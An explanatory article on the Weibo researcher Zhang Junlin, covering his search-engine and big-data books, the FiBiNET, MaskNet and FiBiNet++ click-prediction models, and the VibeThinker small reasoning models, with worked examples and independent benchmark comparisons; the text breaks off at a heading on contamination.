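# Zhang Junlin (张俊林): search engines, Weibo AI research and writing on large language models

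## Who is Zhang Junlin, and what do the two books cover?

Zhang Junlin (张俊林) is a Chinese computer scientist at Sina Weibo, the company that runs one of China's largest social media platforms. Zhang wrote two technical books, one on search engines and one on big data systems. Zhang and colleagues at Weibo published FiBiNET, a model that predicts which items a user will click on, and VibeThinker, a line of small language models for mathematics and programming. Zhang also writes long essays about large language models on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

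Much of Zhang's work before language models concerns how to choose which items to show first when a system holds millions and a person can look at perhaps ten. Zhang first encountered this problem as a student of search.

### Education and career

The fullest account of Zhang's early career is the speaker's note in Zhang's March 2018 slides, *深度学习在CTR预估业务中的应用* ("Applications of Deep Learning in Click-Through Rate Prediction"). According to the note, Zhang took a first degree at Tianjin University and went straight on to doctoral study at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS), in natural language processing and the theory of information retrieval (the study of how to find the documents that answer a query). The note gives no years and does not mention whether Zhang received the doctorate.

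Conference records list a Junlin Zhang at ISCAS as first author of *ISCAS at NTCIR-3* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2002). The name, institute and field match, so this is very probably the same person. NTCIR is a Japanese series of workshops in which research teams run their search systems on the same documents and queries and compare the results. The ISCAS team worked on cross-language search, where the query is in one language and the documents are in another. It combined machine translation with dictionary lookup, searched each language separately, then merged the results into one ranked list. Zhang was also first author of *Applying Language Model into IR Task* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2004), from the next workshop in the series.

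Also in 2004, the institute entered the High Accuracy Retrieval from Documents (HARD) track at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its paper was Sun, Zhang and Sun's *ISCAS at TREC 2004*. The institute had also entered in 2003, but Zhang is not credited on that year's paper, Wu, Du and colleagues' *TREC12 HARD Track at ISCAS*.

The HARD track tested whether a search system does better when it knows something about the person searching. According to *HARD Track Overview in TREC 2004* (Allan, 2004), sixteen sites received 50 search topics and a collection of about 650,000 English documents, mostly newswire, and first ranked documents from the topic descriptions alone. Each site could then send the searcher up to two short forms with clarifying questions, and the searcher had three minutes to fill in each one. The sites also received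 facts about what the searcher wanted, such as the type of article and how familiar the searcher was with the subject. They used these facts and any answers to submit a final ranking. A document on the right topic could still count as a miss if it didn't suit the searcher. Allan gives the example of a highly technical article, which is no use to someone looking for an introduction. For half of the topics, the systems also had to find the relevant passage inside the document. The ISCAS team took part in every aspect of the track.

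Some accounts of Zhang's career also mention a first place in this track. That claim needs to specify a measure, because the evaluation used several. NIST scored whole documents both with and without considering the searcher's preferences, and it scored passages in two ways. In NIST's *Proceedings* (2004), York University reports the top score on one of the passage measures, 0.358 on bpref, which reflects how consistently a system places relevant text ahead of irrelevant text. ISCAS may have led on another measure, but the first place is unconfirmed. Even if confirmed, it would not mean a breakthrough, since Allan found that no group had made huge gains with these techniques.

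Zhang moved into industry after ISCAS, and lists past jobs at the e-commerce company Alibaba, at Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, and at the business software maker Yonyou. Zhang's titles included senior technical expert and technical director, but the note does not match them to companies or give years. It also lists a seat on the council of the Chinese Information Processing Society, a professional body for computing with the Chinese language.

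By March 2018 Zhang was a senior algorithm expert in Weibo's AI Lab. Zhang's later title, "New Technology R&D Lead (Weibo)", comes from the byline of Zhang's *Paradigm Shifts in Large Language Model Research and Future Directions*, an undated English summary of a Zhihu essay. The essay discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so the title dates from then or later. The byline is thin evidence for the job title, but the employer is much less in doubt because Weibo research papers from 2022, November 2025 and June 2026 all carry Zhang's name. In November 2025 a "junlin zhang" profile also appeared on the page of WeiboAI, the company's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

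### 这就是搜索引擎: how a search engine works

Zhang had published both books by the 2018 talk. The search book's full title is 《这就是搜索引擎：核心技术详解》, roughly "This Is the Search Engine: Core Technologies Explained in Detail". Zhang says it won a prize in the "export edition" category of the twelfth national awards for outstanding books. That category is for Chinese titles whose rights publishers sell abroad, so the prize reflects foreign publishers' interest more than engineers' opinion of the book.

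In a 2010 article in a Chinese college journal, Li describes the core technologies of a search engine as a sequence: collect the pages, organise them into an index, and answer queries from that index. A program called a crawler collects the pages. It starts from a list of known web addresses, downloads those pages, extracts their links and adds any new addresses to the list. It also has to revisit pages, because they change.

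The engine cannot read through all the stored pages each time someone types a query. It therefore prepares an inverted index in advance, a table that lists, for each word, the documents containing it. Take a collection of three very short documents:

- D1: "green tea from Fujian"
- D2: "black tea and green tea"
- D3: "black cats from Fujian"

The index for this collection looks as follows. The numbers in brackets are the positions of the word within the document.

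| Word | Documents and positions |
|---|---|
| and | D2 (3) |
| black | D2 (1), D3 (1) |
| cats | D3 (2) |
| from | D1 (3), D3 (3) |
| Fujian | D1 (4), D3 (4) |
| green | D1 (1), D2 (4) |
| tea | D1 (2), D2 (2, 5) |

For the query "black tea", the engine looks up only two rows of the table. "Black" appears in D2 and D3, "tea" appears in D1 and D2, and only D2 is in both lists. The positions show that the two words are next to each other in D2, so it also matches the exact phrase. The amount of computation depends on the length of the two lists and hardly at all on how many other documents the engine holds, so the method still works with billions of pages.

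Chinese text needs another step before this one. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word ends, which is called word segmentation, before it can build a word index. The string 北京大学生 can be split as 北京 / 大学生 ("Beijing university students") or as 北京大学 / 生 ("Peking University" plus "student"), and a wrong split puts the document under the wrong words in the index. Word segmentation and how to represent the index were the two main topics in the single-language part of the 2002 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

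Finding the matching documents is only half of the job, since a common query matches far more pages than anyone will read. The engine has to put them in order. One classic way is to use a language model, in the older and simpler sense that the term had in retrieval research when Zhang and colleagues put it in their 2004 title. The engine treats each document as a bag of words and computes how likely it would be to draw the query from that bag. For a word w and a document D, a basic version of the formula is:

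P(w | D) = ½ × (count of w in D ÷ length of D) + ½ × (count of w in the whole collection ÷ length of the collection)

The second half of the formula prevents a document from scoring zero merely because it lacks one of the words. The score for a query is the product of the values for its words. The three documents have 13 words in total, among them "black" twice and "tea" three times. For the query "black tea":

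- D2 scores 0.177 × 0.315, or about 0.056.
- D3 scores 0.202 × 0.115, or about 0.023.
- D1 scores 0.077 × 0.240, or about 0.018.

D2 correctly ranks first. But D3, the document about black cats, ranks above the one about green tea, and most people who want black tea would prefer the reverse. D3 scores higher because "black" is the rarer word in this collection, so a match on it counts for more. Rare words are usually more informative, and the rule works well in a large collection. Word counts don't show what the searcher means, though, so search engines add other evidence to the score, such as how many other pages link to a page and which results earlier users clicked on.

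### 大数据日知录: data on many machines

The other book, 《大数据日知录：架构与算法》 (roughly "Big Data Notebook: Architecture and Algorithms"), is about systems for data too large for a single computer, as a web index soon becomes. The Chinese title borrows the name of the *Rizhilu*, the "record of daily learning" that the scholar Gu Yanwu kept in the seventeenth century. The subtitle marks this as a book for engineers who have to design such systems or understand their internals.

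Spreading data over many machines creates problems that a programmer with one database never faces. *About this Book*, the publisher Manning's description of another title on big data, calls these challenges unfamiliar to most developers. One basic problem is deciding which machine holds which record.

Suppose a company stores records on four machines, numbered 0 to 3. A simple way to assign each record to a machine is to turn its name into a large number with a fixed formula (a hash function), divide by four, and use the remainder as the machine number. A record with the hash value 7 goes to machine 3, because 7 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 3. Any computer in the system can find the record by repeating the calculation, without a central directory, and the load spreads evenly.

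When the company buys a fifth machine, the rule divides by five instead of four. Dividing 7 by 5 leaves 2, so the record has to move from machine 3 to machine 2. Most other records have to move too, because only four of any 20 consecutive hash values give the same remainder for both divisors. Adding one machine therefore forces the company to move 80% of its data just when the system is short of capacity. Losing a machine also forces most of the data to move.

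Consistent hashing is the standard remedy. It arranges the possible hash values in a circle and assigns each machine a point on it. Each record belongs to the first machine clockwise from the record's own point. When a fifth machine is added, it takes over only the stretch between the previous machine's point and its own. On average, a fifth of the records move, all to the new machine. Any scheme that ends with an even load must move at least that many, because the new machine has to hold a fifth of the records. With only one point per machine, the stretches are very uneven, so in practice each machine gets a hundred or more points scattered around the circle.

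A simple way to keep data available when one machine fails is to also store a copy of each record on the next two machines clockwise around the circle. But when a user changes a record on one machine, the other two briefly hold the old version. The designer has to choose between making users wait until all the copies match and letting some users read stale data.

### From search to recommendation and language models

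Zhang's later work moves away from the typed query. A recommender system chooses and ranks items for a user who has not typed a query, so it has to infer what the user wants from other evidence, such as past clicks, the user's profile and the properties of each item. A large language model (LLM) estimates how probable a sequence of words is, as in the tea example, and Qiu (2024) defines language models of any size this way. An LLM does this with a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The numbers that training adjusts are the network's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Qin, Gu and colleagues (2025) put the typical LLM at billions of parameters or more. Training begins with pretraining on general text, which needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the right answer for each prediction. Post-training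 then shapes the model for particular tasks, such as reasoning or holding a conversation. A scaling law is an empirical rule that relates a model's error to its size, its data and the amount of computation used in training. It is usually a power law, in which the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by a constant fraction each time the model doubles in size. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, each doubling would remove about 7% of that error, so each further 7% reduction requires doubling the number of parameters again.

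## What did Zhang's team contribute to recommender systems at Weibo?

The main click-prediction models from Zhang's team at Weibo are FiBiNET (2019), MaskNet (2021) and FiBiNet++ (2023), a smaller successor to FiBiNET. Zhang is the last of three authors on each paper, so the credit belongs to the team.

### Predicting clicks in a feed

Social feeds often choose posts and advertisements using click-through rate (CTR) prediction, which estimates the probability that a particular user will click on each candidate. *BarsCTR* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) divides the inputs into three groups: the user's profile (age, city), the item's profile (category, tags) and the context (hour, position on the page). Each kind of information, such as "city", is a field, and each value in a field, such as "Beijing", is a feature.

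Engineers train the model on logs of past displays, with the label y = 1 for a click and y = 0 for no click. If the model's estimate is p, its error on one display is the log loss:

loss = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

An estimate of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 if the user clicks and 0.22 if the user doesn't. Researchers mostly compare finished models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Models usually differ in the third decimal place, but the usual rule of thumb is that a gain of 0.001 matters commercially for a service with a very large user base.

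The hard part is feature interaction, the joint effect of two or more features on the prediction. Suppose equal numbers of students and retirees see equal amounts of exam news and gardening posts. Students click on 12% of the exam news and 2% of the gardening posts, while retirees do the reverse. Each group's overall click rate is then 7%, and so is each topic's. A model that gives each feature its own weight and adds the weights will predict 7% for all four combinations, so it can't rank exam news higher for students or gardening posts higher for retirees.

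Storing a separate weight for every combination would work in this example but not in a real system, which has millions of features and logs in which most combinations never occur. The factorization machine, a standard model from 2010, instead learns a short list of numbers (an embedding) for each feature and multiplies the lists together. In the example, one number per feature is enough: +1 for students and exam news, −1 for retirees and gardening. The product is +1 for the two combinations that attract clicks and −1 for the other two. Because each number belongs to a single feature, the model can also score combinations it has never seen.

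### FiBiNET: weighting fields and combining pairs

Factorization machines treat every field as equally important and combine embeddings in a very simple way. *FiBiNET* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2019) changes both. Its name, short for "Feature Importance and Bilinear feature Interaction NETwork", refers to the two changes.

The model first turns each of the f fields into an embedding eᵢ of k numbers. A "squeeze-and-excitation" layer, which the team borrowed from image recognition, then computes a weight for each field in three steps:

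- Squeeze: average the k numbers of each embedding, which leaves one number zᵢ per field.
- Excitation: pass all the averages Z through two small neural layers, A = σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁ Z)), to get one weight aᵢ per field. W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned numbers, and σ₁ and σ₂ both replace negative values with zero. With 39 fields, the first layer narrows 39 numbers to 13 and the second widens them to 39 again, so each field's weight depends on all the others.
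- Re-weight: multiply each embedding by its weight, vᵢ = aᵢeᵢ.

The weights differ for every example, and a weight of zero removes a field's effect. Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with income prediction, where a person's occupation matters more than their hobbies. *FAT-DeepFFM* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2019), by the same three authors with Junlin Zhang listed first, also weights features before combining them.

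The bilinear layer combines each pair of fields. Older models either multiply two embeddings number by number and keep the resulting list (the Hadamard product, written ⊙) or add that list up into a single number (the inner product). FiBiNET first passes one embedding through a learned k × k matrix W:

pᵢⱼ = (vᵢW) ⊙ vⱼ

If vᵢ = (1, 2) and vⱼ = (3, 1), their Hadamard product is (3, 2), which multiplies only numbers in the same position. If W swaps the two positions, vᵢW is (2, 1) and the result is (6, 1). Because W is learned, the model can combine any number in one embedding with any number in the other. The team tested one matrix for the whole model, one per field and one per pair of fields. With 39 fields and k = 10, these need 100, 3,900 and 74,100 parameters respectively.

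FiBiNET does this for both the original and the re-weighted embeddings, then joins the results and feeds them to an ordinary deep neural network, which outputs the click probability.

Huang and colleagues tested FiBiNET on two public advertising logs, Criteo (45 million examples, 39 fields) and Avazu (40 million examples, 24 fields). It reached an AUC of 0.8103 on Criteo, against 0.8091 for xDeepFM, the best competing model. On Avazu it reached 0.7832 against 0.7808. The leads of 0.0012 on Criteo and 0.0024 on Avazu both exceed the 0.001 threshold.

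The team also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. Without the deep network, the weighting layer and the bilinear layer both clearly help. On Criteo, AUC falls from 0.8037 to 0.7962 without the weighting layer and to 0.7986 without the bilinear layer. With the deep network, the drops are only 0.0006 and 0.0011, respectively. When the team kept the pairs but used the plain Hadamard product throughout, the deep model scored 0.8105 on Criteo, at least as high as every bilinear version in the paper. The deep network can apparently learn most of what the matrix W adds.

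### The cost of the pairs, and FiBiNet++

Thirty-nine fields make 39 × 38 ÷ 2 = 741 pairs. FiBiNET computes each pair twice, producing a list of 10 numbers each time, so 14,820 numbers enter the deep network. The network's first layer has 400 units, each with a weight for every input, which makes 5,928,000 weights. Feeding in the 39 embeddings directly would take 156,000. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of fields, so doubling the fields would roughly quadruple the number of first-layer weights.

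In *FiBiNet++*, first author Pengtao Zhang and two co-authors (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2023) called this size an obstacle to wider use and redesigned the model. They dropped the second set of pairs and a linear part that held one weight per feature. They also replaced the Hadamard product with an inner product, so each pair gives one number instead of ten. In the example above, (6, 1) becomes 7.

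They then put a "low-rank layer" of 50 units between the 741 pair scores and the 400 units of the deep network. The layer is linear, so it amounts to replacing one 741 × 400 matrix with the product of two thin ones, 741 × 50 and 50 × 400. This works if the 741 scores mostly vary together in 50 or fewer independent ways. The idea came from LoRA, a method for adapting large language models with little compute by training thin matrices. A finer version of the weighting layer, with a weight for each number in an embedding, makes up for some of what the team removed.

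The savings on Criteo work out as follows:

| Parameters outside the embeddings | FiBiNET | FiBiNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs into the first layer | 5,928,000 | 57,050 |
| Re-weighted embeddings into the first layer | none | 156,000 |
| Linear part | about 1,000,000 | none |
| Weighting layer | about 1,000 | about 28,000 |
| Rest of the deep network | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Total | about 7.25 million | about 0.56 million |

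These totals match the paper's. The reduction is 12.9-fold on Criteo, 12.7-fold on Avazu and 16-fold on KDD12, a third advertising dataset. By this arithmetic, most of the reduction comes from changes other than the low-rank layer, although the paper attributes most of it to that layer. Without the layer, the pairs would need 296,400 weights and the whole model about 0.80 million, so the other changes alone shrink the model about ninefold. The low-rank layer then reduces it from 0.80 million to 0.56 million.

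The count also leaves out the embeddings. A linear part of a million weights implies about a million features. At 10 numbers each, their embeddings take up about 10 million parameters, which FiBiNet++ doesn't reduce, so total storage on Criteo falls by only about 40%. The gain in speed is more useful in practice. The time to score a batch of examples fell from 58 to 11 milliseconds on Criteo, from 12 to 7 on Avazu and from 8 to 5 on KDD12.

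Accuracy, measured by AUC, rose from 0.8073 to 0.8110 on Criteo and from 0.7952 to 0.7998 on KDD12. The rise on Avazu, from 0.7912 to 0.7915, is too small to matter. In the same experiments, the original FiBiNET only tied with a plain deep network on Criteo, despite having fifteen times as many parameters.

### MaskNet and Twitter's ranker

Wang, She and Zhang (2021), in *MaskNet*, started from a weakness of ordinary neural layers. Such a layer adds up weighted inputs, and earlier research had found this an inefficient way to learn products, which is what feature interactions mostly are. MaskNet builds multiplication into the network. Two small layers read all of an example's embeddings and produce a "mask", a list of multipliers:

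mask = W₂ × ReLU(W₁ × embeddings + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The model multiplies the embeddings by the mask, number by number, and passes the result through an ordinary layer. These blocks can be chained, with each later block masking the previous block's output, or several can work side by side on the same embeddings. FiBiNET's weighting layer also multiplies, but it gives each field a single weight and acts only on the embeddings.

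MaskNet with side-by-side blocks scored 0.8124 on Criteo, compared with 0.8064 for xDeepFM. Removing the mask lowered MaskNet's score to 0.8093. MaskNet also led on Avazu and on a Microsoft dataset that records malware infections rather than clicks. The comparison didn't include FiBiNET.

MaskNet's best-known user is Twitter, now X, which published much of its recommendation code in 2023. The code's introductory file, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists the "heavy ranker" for the "For You" feed among the released models. Twitter's post describes the ranker as a neural network of about 48 million parameters that scores roughly 1,500 candidate tweets, but doesn't give its design. *Reference & Glossary*, a third-party guide to the code, identifies the network as MaskNet and gives the same size. According to the guide, the network predicts 15 kinds of engagement at once, such as likes and replies,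 and the tweet's score is a weighted sum of these predictions.

This is good evidence that the design worked in a very large product in 2023, though it doesn't extend to X's current ranker. It also doesn't make the Weibo team responsible for what Twitter's users saw, since Twitter chose the data and the weights. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

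### Independent tests

Papers that introduce a model nearly always report that it outperforms others. Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, tested such claims by running 24 CTR models under the same conditions, in more than 7,000 experiments. They tuned each model's settings, such as the number of layers, to get the best performance they could. After this tuning, many of the differences between models nearly vanished. On Criteo with embeddings of 16 numbers, a plain deep network scored 0.8140 and the best of the 24 models scored 0.8148.

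FiBiNET did well on one dataset and not on the other. On Avazu it came second with embeddings of 16 numbers and first with 40, where its lead over the runner-up was 0.0002. On Criteo it scored 0.8131 with the smaller embeddings, below the plain network. DeepFM, a popular model that combines a factorization machine with a deep network, is a useful yardstick because all of these studies include it:

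| AUC | Criteo: FiBiNET | Criteo: DeepFM | Avazu: FiBiNET | Avazu: DeepFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (Weibo) | 0.8103 | 0.8085 | 0.7832 | 0.7786 |
| Zhang and colleagues, FiBiNet++ (Weibo) | 0.8073 | 0.8058 | 0.7912 | 0.7864 |
| Zhu and colleagues, embeddings of 16 | 0.8131 | 0.8143 | 0.7953 | 0.7930 |
| Zhu and colleagues, embeddings of 40 | 0.8134 | 0.8141 | 0.8003 | 0.7962 |
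| Ou, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Dual-Stream MLP is All You Need for CTR Prediction* | 0.8128 | 0.8134 | 0.7622 | 0.7638 |

Each study prepared the data differently, so only comparisons within a row are fair. On Criteo, FiBiNET beats DeepFM in both Weibo papers but loses to it in all three independent comparisons.

Tuning is the most likely reason. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Criteo, FiBiNET scored 0.8088 with its published settings and 0.8134 after tuning. That gain of 0.0046 is almost four times FiBiNET's original lead over xDeepFM. They also cite the FiBiNET paper as an example of a common flaw, reusing rivals' settings from earlier papers on a different split of the data. MaskNet's lead of 0.0060 over xDeepFM is larger, but tuning raised FiBiNET's score on Avazu by 0.0066, so settings alone could account for a lead that size. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ou and colleagues tested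 MaskNet.

By 2026 newer models had overtaken FiBiNET. Ou and colleagues' own model did best in their comparison, scoring 0.8152 on Criteo and 0.7670 on Avazu. It consists of two plain neural networks, one of which learns by imitating a more complex model, so it needs no special layer for pairs. FiBiNET took about a second per measurement on Criteo, against 25 milliseconds for DeepFM, while on Avazu the two were about equally fast. The extra pairs on Criteo explain only about a threefold slowdown, so the one-second figure is probably due largely to the particular software. MaskNet's approach has lasted better. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FCN*, place it in a line of models that build multiplication into the deep network itself, including the later PEPNet and FINAL.

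### Evidence of use at Weibo

Huang and colleagues cite ranking Weibo's feed as a reason for their research, but they and the MaskNet and FiBiNet++ teams report results only on public datasets, none of them from Weibo or any other social feed.

Such offline scores only imperfectly predict how a model would perform in a live product. The teams split their data at random, so a model could train on clicks that happened after the ones it had to predict. The logs also contain only items that an earlier system had selected. Companies usually address these problems with a live experiment, giving the new model to a random share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Weibo may well have run such experiments, since its own engineers built these models and FiBiNet++ addresses practical problems of size and speed, but the three papers don't report any.

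## How do Weibo's VibeThinker models reason well with few parameters?

VibeThinker-1.5B (November 2025) and VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) are small language models for verifiable reasoning, meaning mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a program can check. They have 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, while some of the models Weibo compares them with have hundreds of billions or more. Weibo made each one by post-training a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family that had already been trained on large amounts of mathematics or code. The post-training concentrated on a narrow range of skills.

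*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1.5B model, and *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Sen Xu is the first author of both reports. Zhang is the last of ten authors on the first and of nine on the second, and is one of the two contacts. The last author is often a team's senior member, but the credit belongs to the team, as it does for the click-prediction papers.

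### Varied solutions first

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example questions with worked answers. It then moved to reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the model according to the rewards its own answers receive, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Engineers save copies of the model (checkpoints) during SFT and have to choose one as the starting point for RL. According to Xu and colleagues, the usual choice is the checkpoint with the best Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. The Weibo team chose by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts does. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then:

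Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a narrow checkpoint always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its Pass@1 and Pass@8 are both 40%. A more varied checkpoint has a 30% chance of solving each problem, so its Pass@1 is 30%, but its Pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The varied checkpoint is the better starting point for RL, because RL learns by comparing good and bad attempts at the same problem, and the narrow checkpoint never produces both.

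For VibeThinker-1.5B, the team divided mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and used a language model to write test problems for each. They measured Pass@K at regular intervals during SFT and kept the best checkpoint for each subject. Then they merged the four checkpoints by averaging each parameter. This works because the checkpoints came from the same training process and were still similar, whereas averaging unrelated networks would produce nonsense. Xu and colleagues write that the merged model also did very well on Pass@1, though they give no figures.

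Other teams have found the same thing. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which describes a 3B model for the mathematics of wireless signals, reports that RL gave noticeably worse results when it started from the final SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one, probably because the model's answers had become too uniform. *Towards Robust Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) also uses Pass@K to choose a checkpoint, but requires the candidates to have similar Pass@1. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) argues that variety can also come from the training examples, using solutions that twelve models wrote and an answer checker accepted. It is harder to say how much the choice of checkpoints added to VibeThinker, because Xu and colleagues publish no run without it.

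### MGPO: practice on half-solved problems

In the RL phase, the model attempts each problem several times. The standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 6 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them.

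The Weibo team's version, MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization (MGPO), multiplies each advantage by a weight w. The weight depends on p, the share of attempts that were correct:

D = p × ln(p ÷ 0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.5)

w = exp(−γ × D)

D measures how far the results are from an even split, and the scale factor γ controls how fast the weight falls as D grows. "MaxEnt" stands for maximum entropy: the outcome of an attempt is most uncertain when half of them succeed. With γ set to 1 for illustration, 8 attempts give these weights:

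| Correct attempts | D | MGPO weight | GRPO's built-in weight | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.131 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.316 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The formula is symmetrical, so 2 and 1 correct attempts get the same weights as 6 and 7.

GRPO already gives the most weight to half-solved problems, as *MCPO* (2026) points out. The average size of its advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and this peaks when p is 0.5. MGPO therefore strengthens a weighting that GRPO already has. In this example, a problem that the model solves 7 times out of 8 has 48% of the influence of a half-solved one, compared with 66% under plain GRPO.

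### VibeThinker-1.5B: scores and cost

The main tests were AIME and HMMT, two American mathematics contests for school students, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The scores are percentages, and VibeThinker's mathematics scores are averages over 64 attempts per problem.

| | Base model | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
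| AIME24 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 79.8 | – |
| AIME25 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| HMMT25 | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 | 79.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 65.9 | – |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.0 | 51.1 | – | 68.7 |

R1 is a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, more than 400 times as many as VibeThinker-1.5B. Each of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so VibeThinker's lead is about a seventh of a problem on AIME24, effectively a tie, and between two and three problems on HMMT25. R1 was clearly better at programming. DeepSeek had updated R1 six months before the VibeThinker report, and the updated version scores far higher than VibeThinker on both 2025 contests.

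VibeThinker's lead over other small models is more impressive. DeepSeek's 1.5B model, trained from the same Qwen base, scored 22.7 on AIME25. The best of the other 1.5B models in the report scored 34.4, less than half of VibeThinker's 74.4.

Xu and colleagues put the training cost at $7,800, for 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. This covers the computing time for SFT and RL but not Alibaba's pretraining of the base model, so the report's abstract is too broad in calling it the "total training cost". The figure also doesn't appear to include the cost of producing the training data, most of which came from public datasets, with the rest generated by the team. They call their SFT method "distillation", which usually means training a model on a stronger model's output, but they don't name a teacher model or give the cost of its output. They put the cost of R1's post-training at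 $294,000, about 38 times as much as VibeThinker's.

### What changed in VibeThinker-3B

The 3B model starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and its supervised fine-tuning data was made with stronger models. The team rewrote problems that had reliable answers or tests into new ones. Unnamed "strong teacher models" solved each new problem several times, and the team treated the majority answer as correct. It kept several correct solutions per problem to preserve variety.

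SFT now had two stages. The first used all the data, and the second used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts. As before, the team picked checkpoints by Pass@K and merged them.

For RL, the team also changed the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. With the 1.5B model, they had started at 16K tokens and later expanded to 32K. When they tried a gradual expansion on the 3B model, the short early window cut off long solutions, and the model learned to stop reasoning too soon. It never fully recovered, so they used a 64K window throughout. Xu and colleagues suspect that the short window had helped the 1.5B model by cutting off rambling, and that the 3B model rambled little because its training data was cleaner.

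Training used MGPO on mathematics, then programming, then science questions. A program checked final answers in mathematics, ran code against tests, and matched answers or multiple-choice options in science. At the end of the mathematics stage, the team slightly adjusted the rewards for correct solutions to favor shorter ones, while wrong answers still got zero. The adjustments sum to zero within each group. If three correct solutions have 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84.

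Training in one subject can erode skills from an earlier one. The team therefore collected correct solutions from the checkpoints at the end of each subject and trained a single model on them, a step they call self-distillation. They favoured solutions to which this model still assigned a fairly low probability, since it would learn little from those it was already likely to produce, but left out the least probable ones, which may just be noise. A final round of RL trained the model to follow instructions about format and content.

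The team also devised a way to get better answers from the finished model by using more computation, which they call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR). The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, extracts five key claims from each, and checks every claim. A solution's reliability is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power:

- 5 of 5 claims pass: 1
- 4 of 5 pass: 0.8⁵, or 0.33
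- 3 of 5 pass: 0.6⁵, or 0.08

The final answer is the one with the highest total reliability. A single flawless solution narrowly outweighs three solutions with one bad claim each, whose reliabilities total 0.98. This checking raises the AIME26 score from 94.3 to 97.1. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, an independent reading of the report, Raschka recommends keeping such scores separate from ordinary ones because the checking takes extra computation.

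### VibeThinker-3B against larger models

These are the scores without checking, next to those of five large models and one small one. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OJBench is another programming test.

| | Released | AIME26 | HMMT25 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 |
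| DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | December 2025 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1T) | early 2026 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 |
| GLM-5 (744B) | February 2026 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 95.1 | 92.9 | 78.5 | 84.8 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | early 2026 | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 |

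At least three of the large models already had successors when the report came out: Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appear in the report's own programming comparison, and DeepSeek V4, which is on LLM Stats' *HMMT Feb 26* leaderboard. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 now have successors too.

Xu and colleagues describe these results as frontier-level. That holds on AIME26, but the test hardly separates the five large models, which score within about one problem of each other. VibeThinker trails all five by 2 to 7 points on IMO-AnswerBench, and trails the four that have scores on OJBench by 10 to 20. It also does much worse than the large models on a test of scientific knowledge. Raschka notes that the comparison scores come from various reports and leaderboards, not from one shared set of tests, which makes small differences unreliable. VibeThinker's lead over Qwen3.5-4B, 28 points on IMO-AnswerBench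 and 18 on LiveCodeBench, is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Contamination and fresh contests

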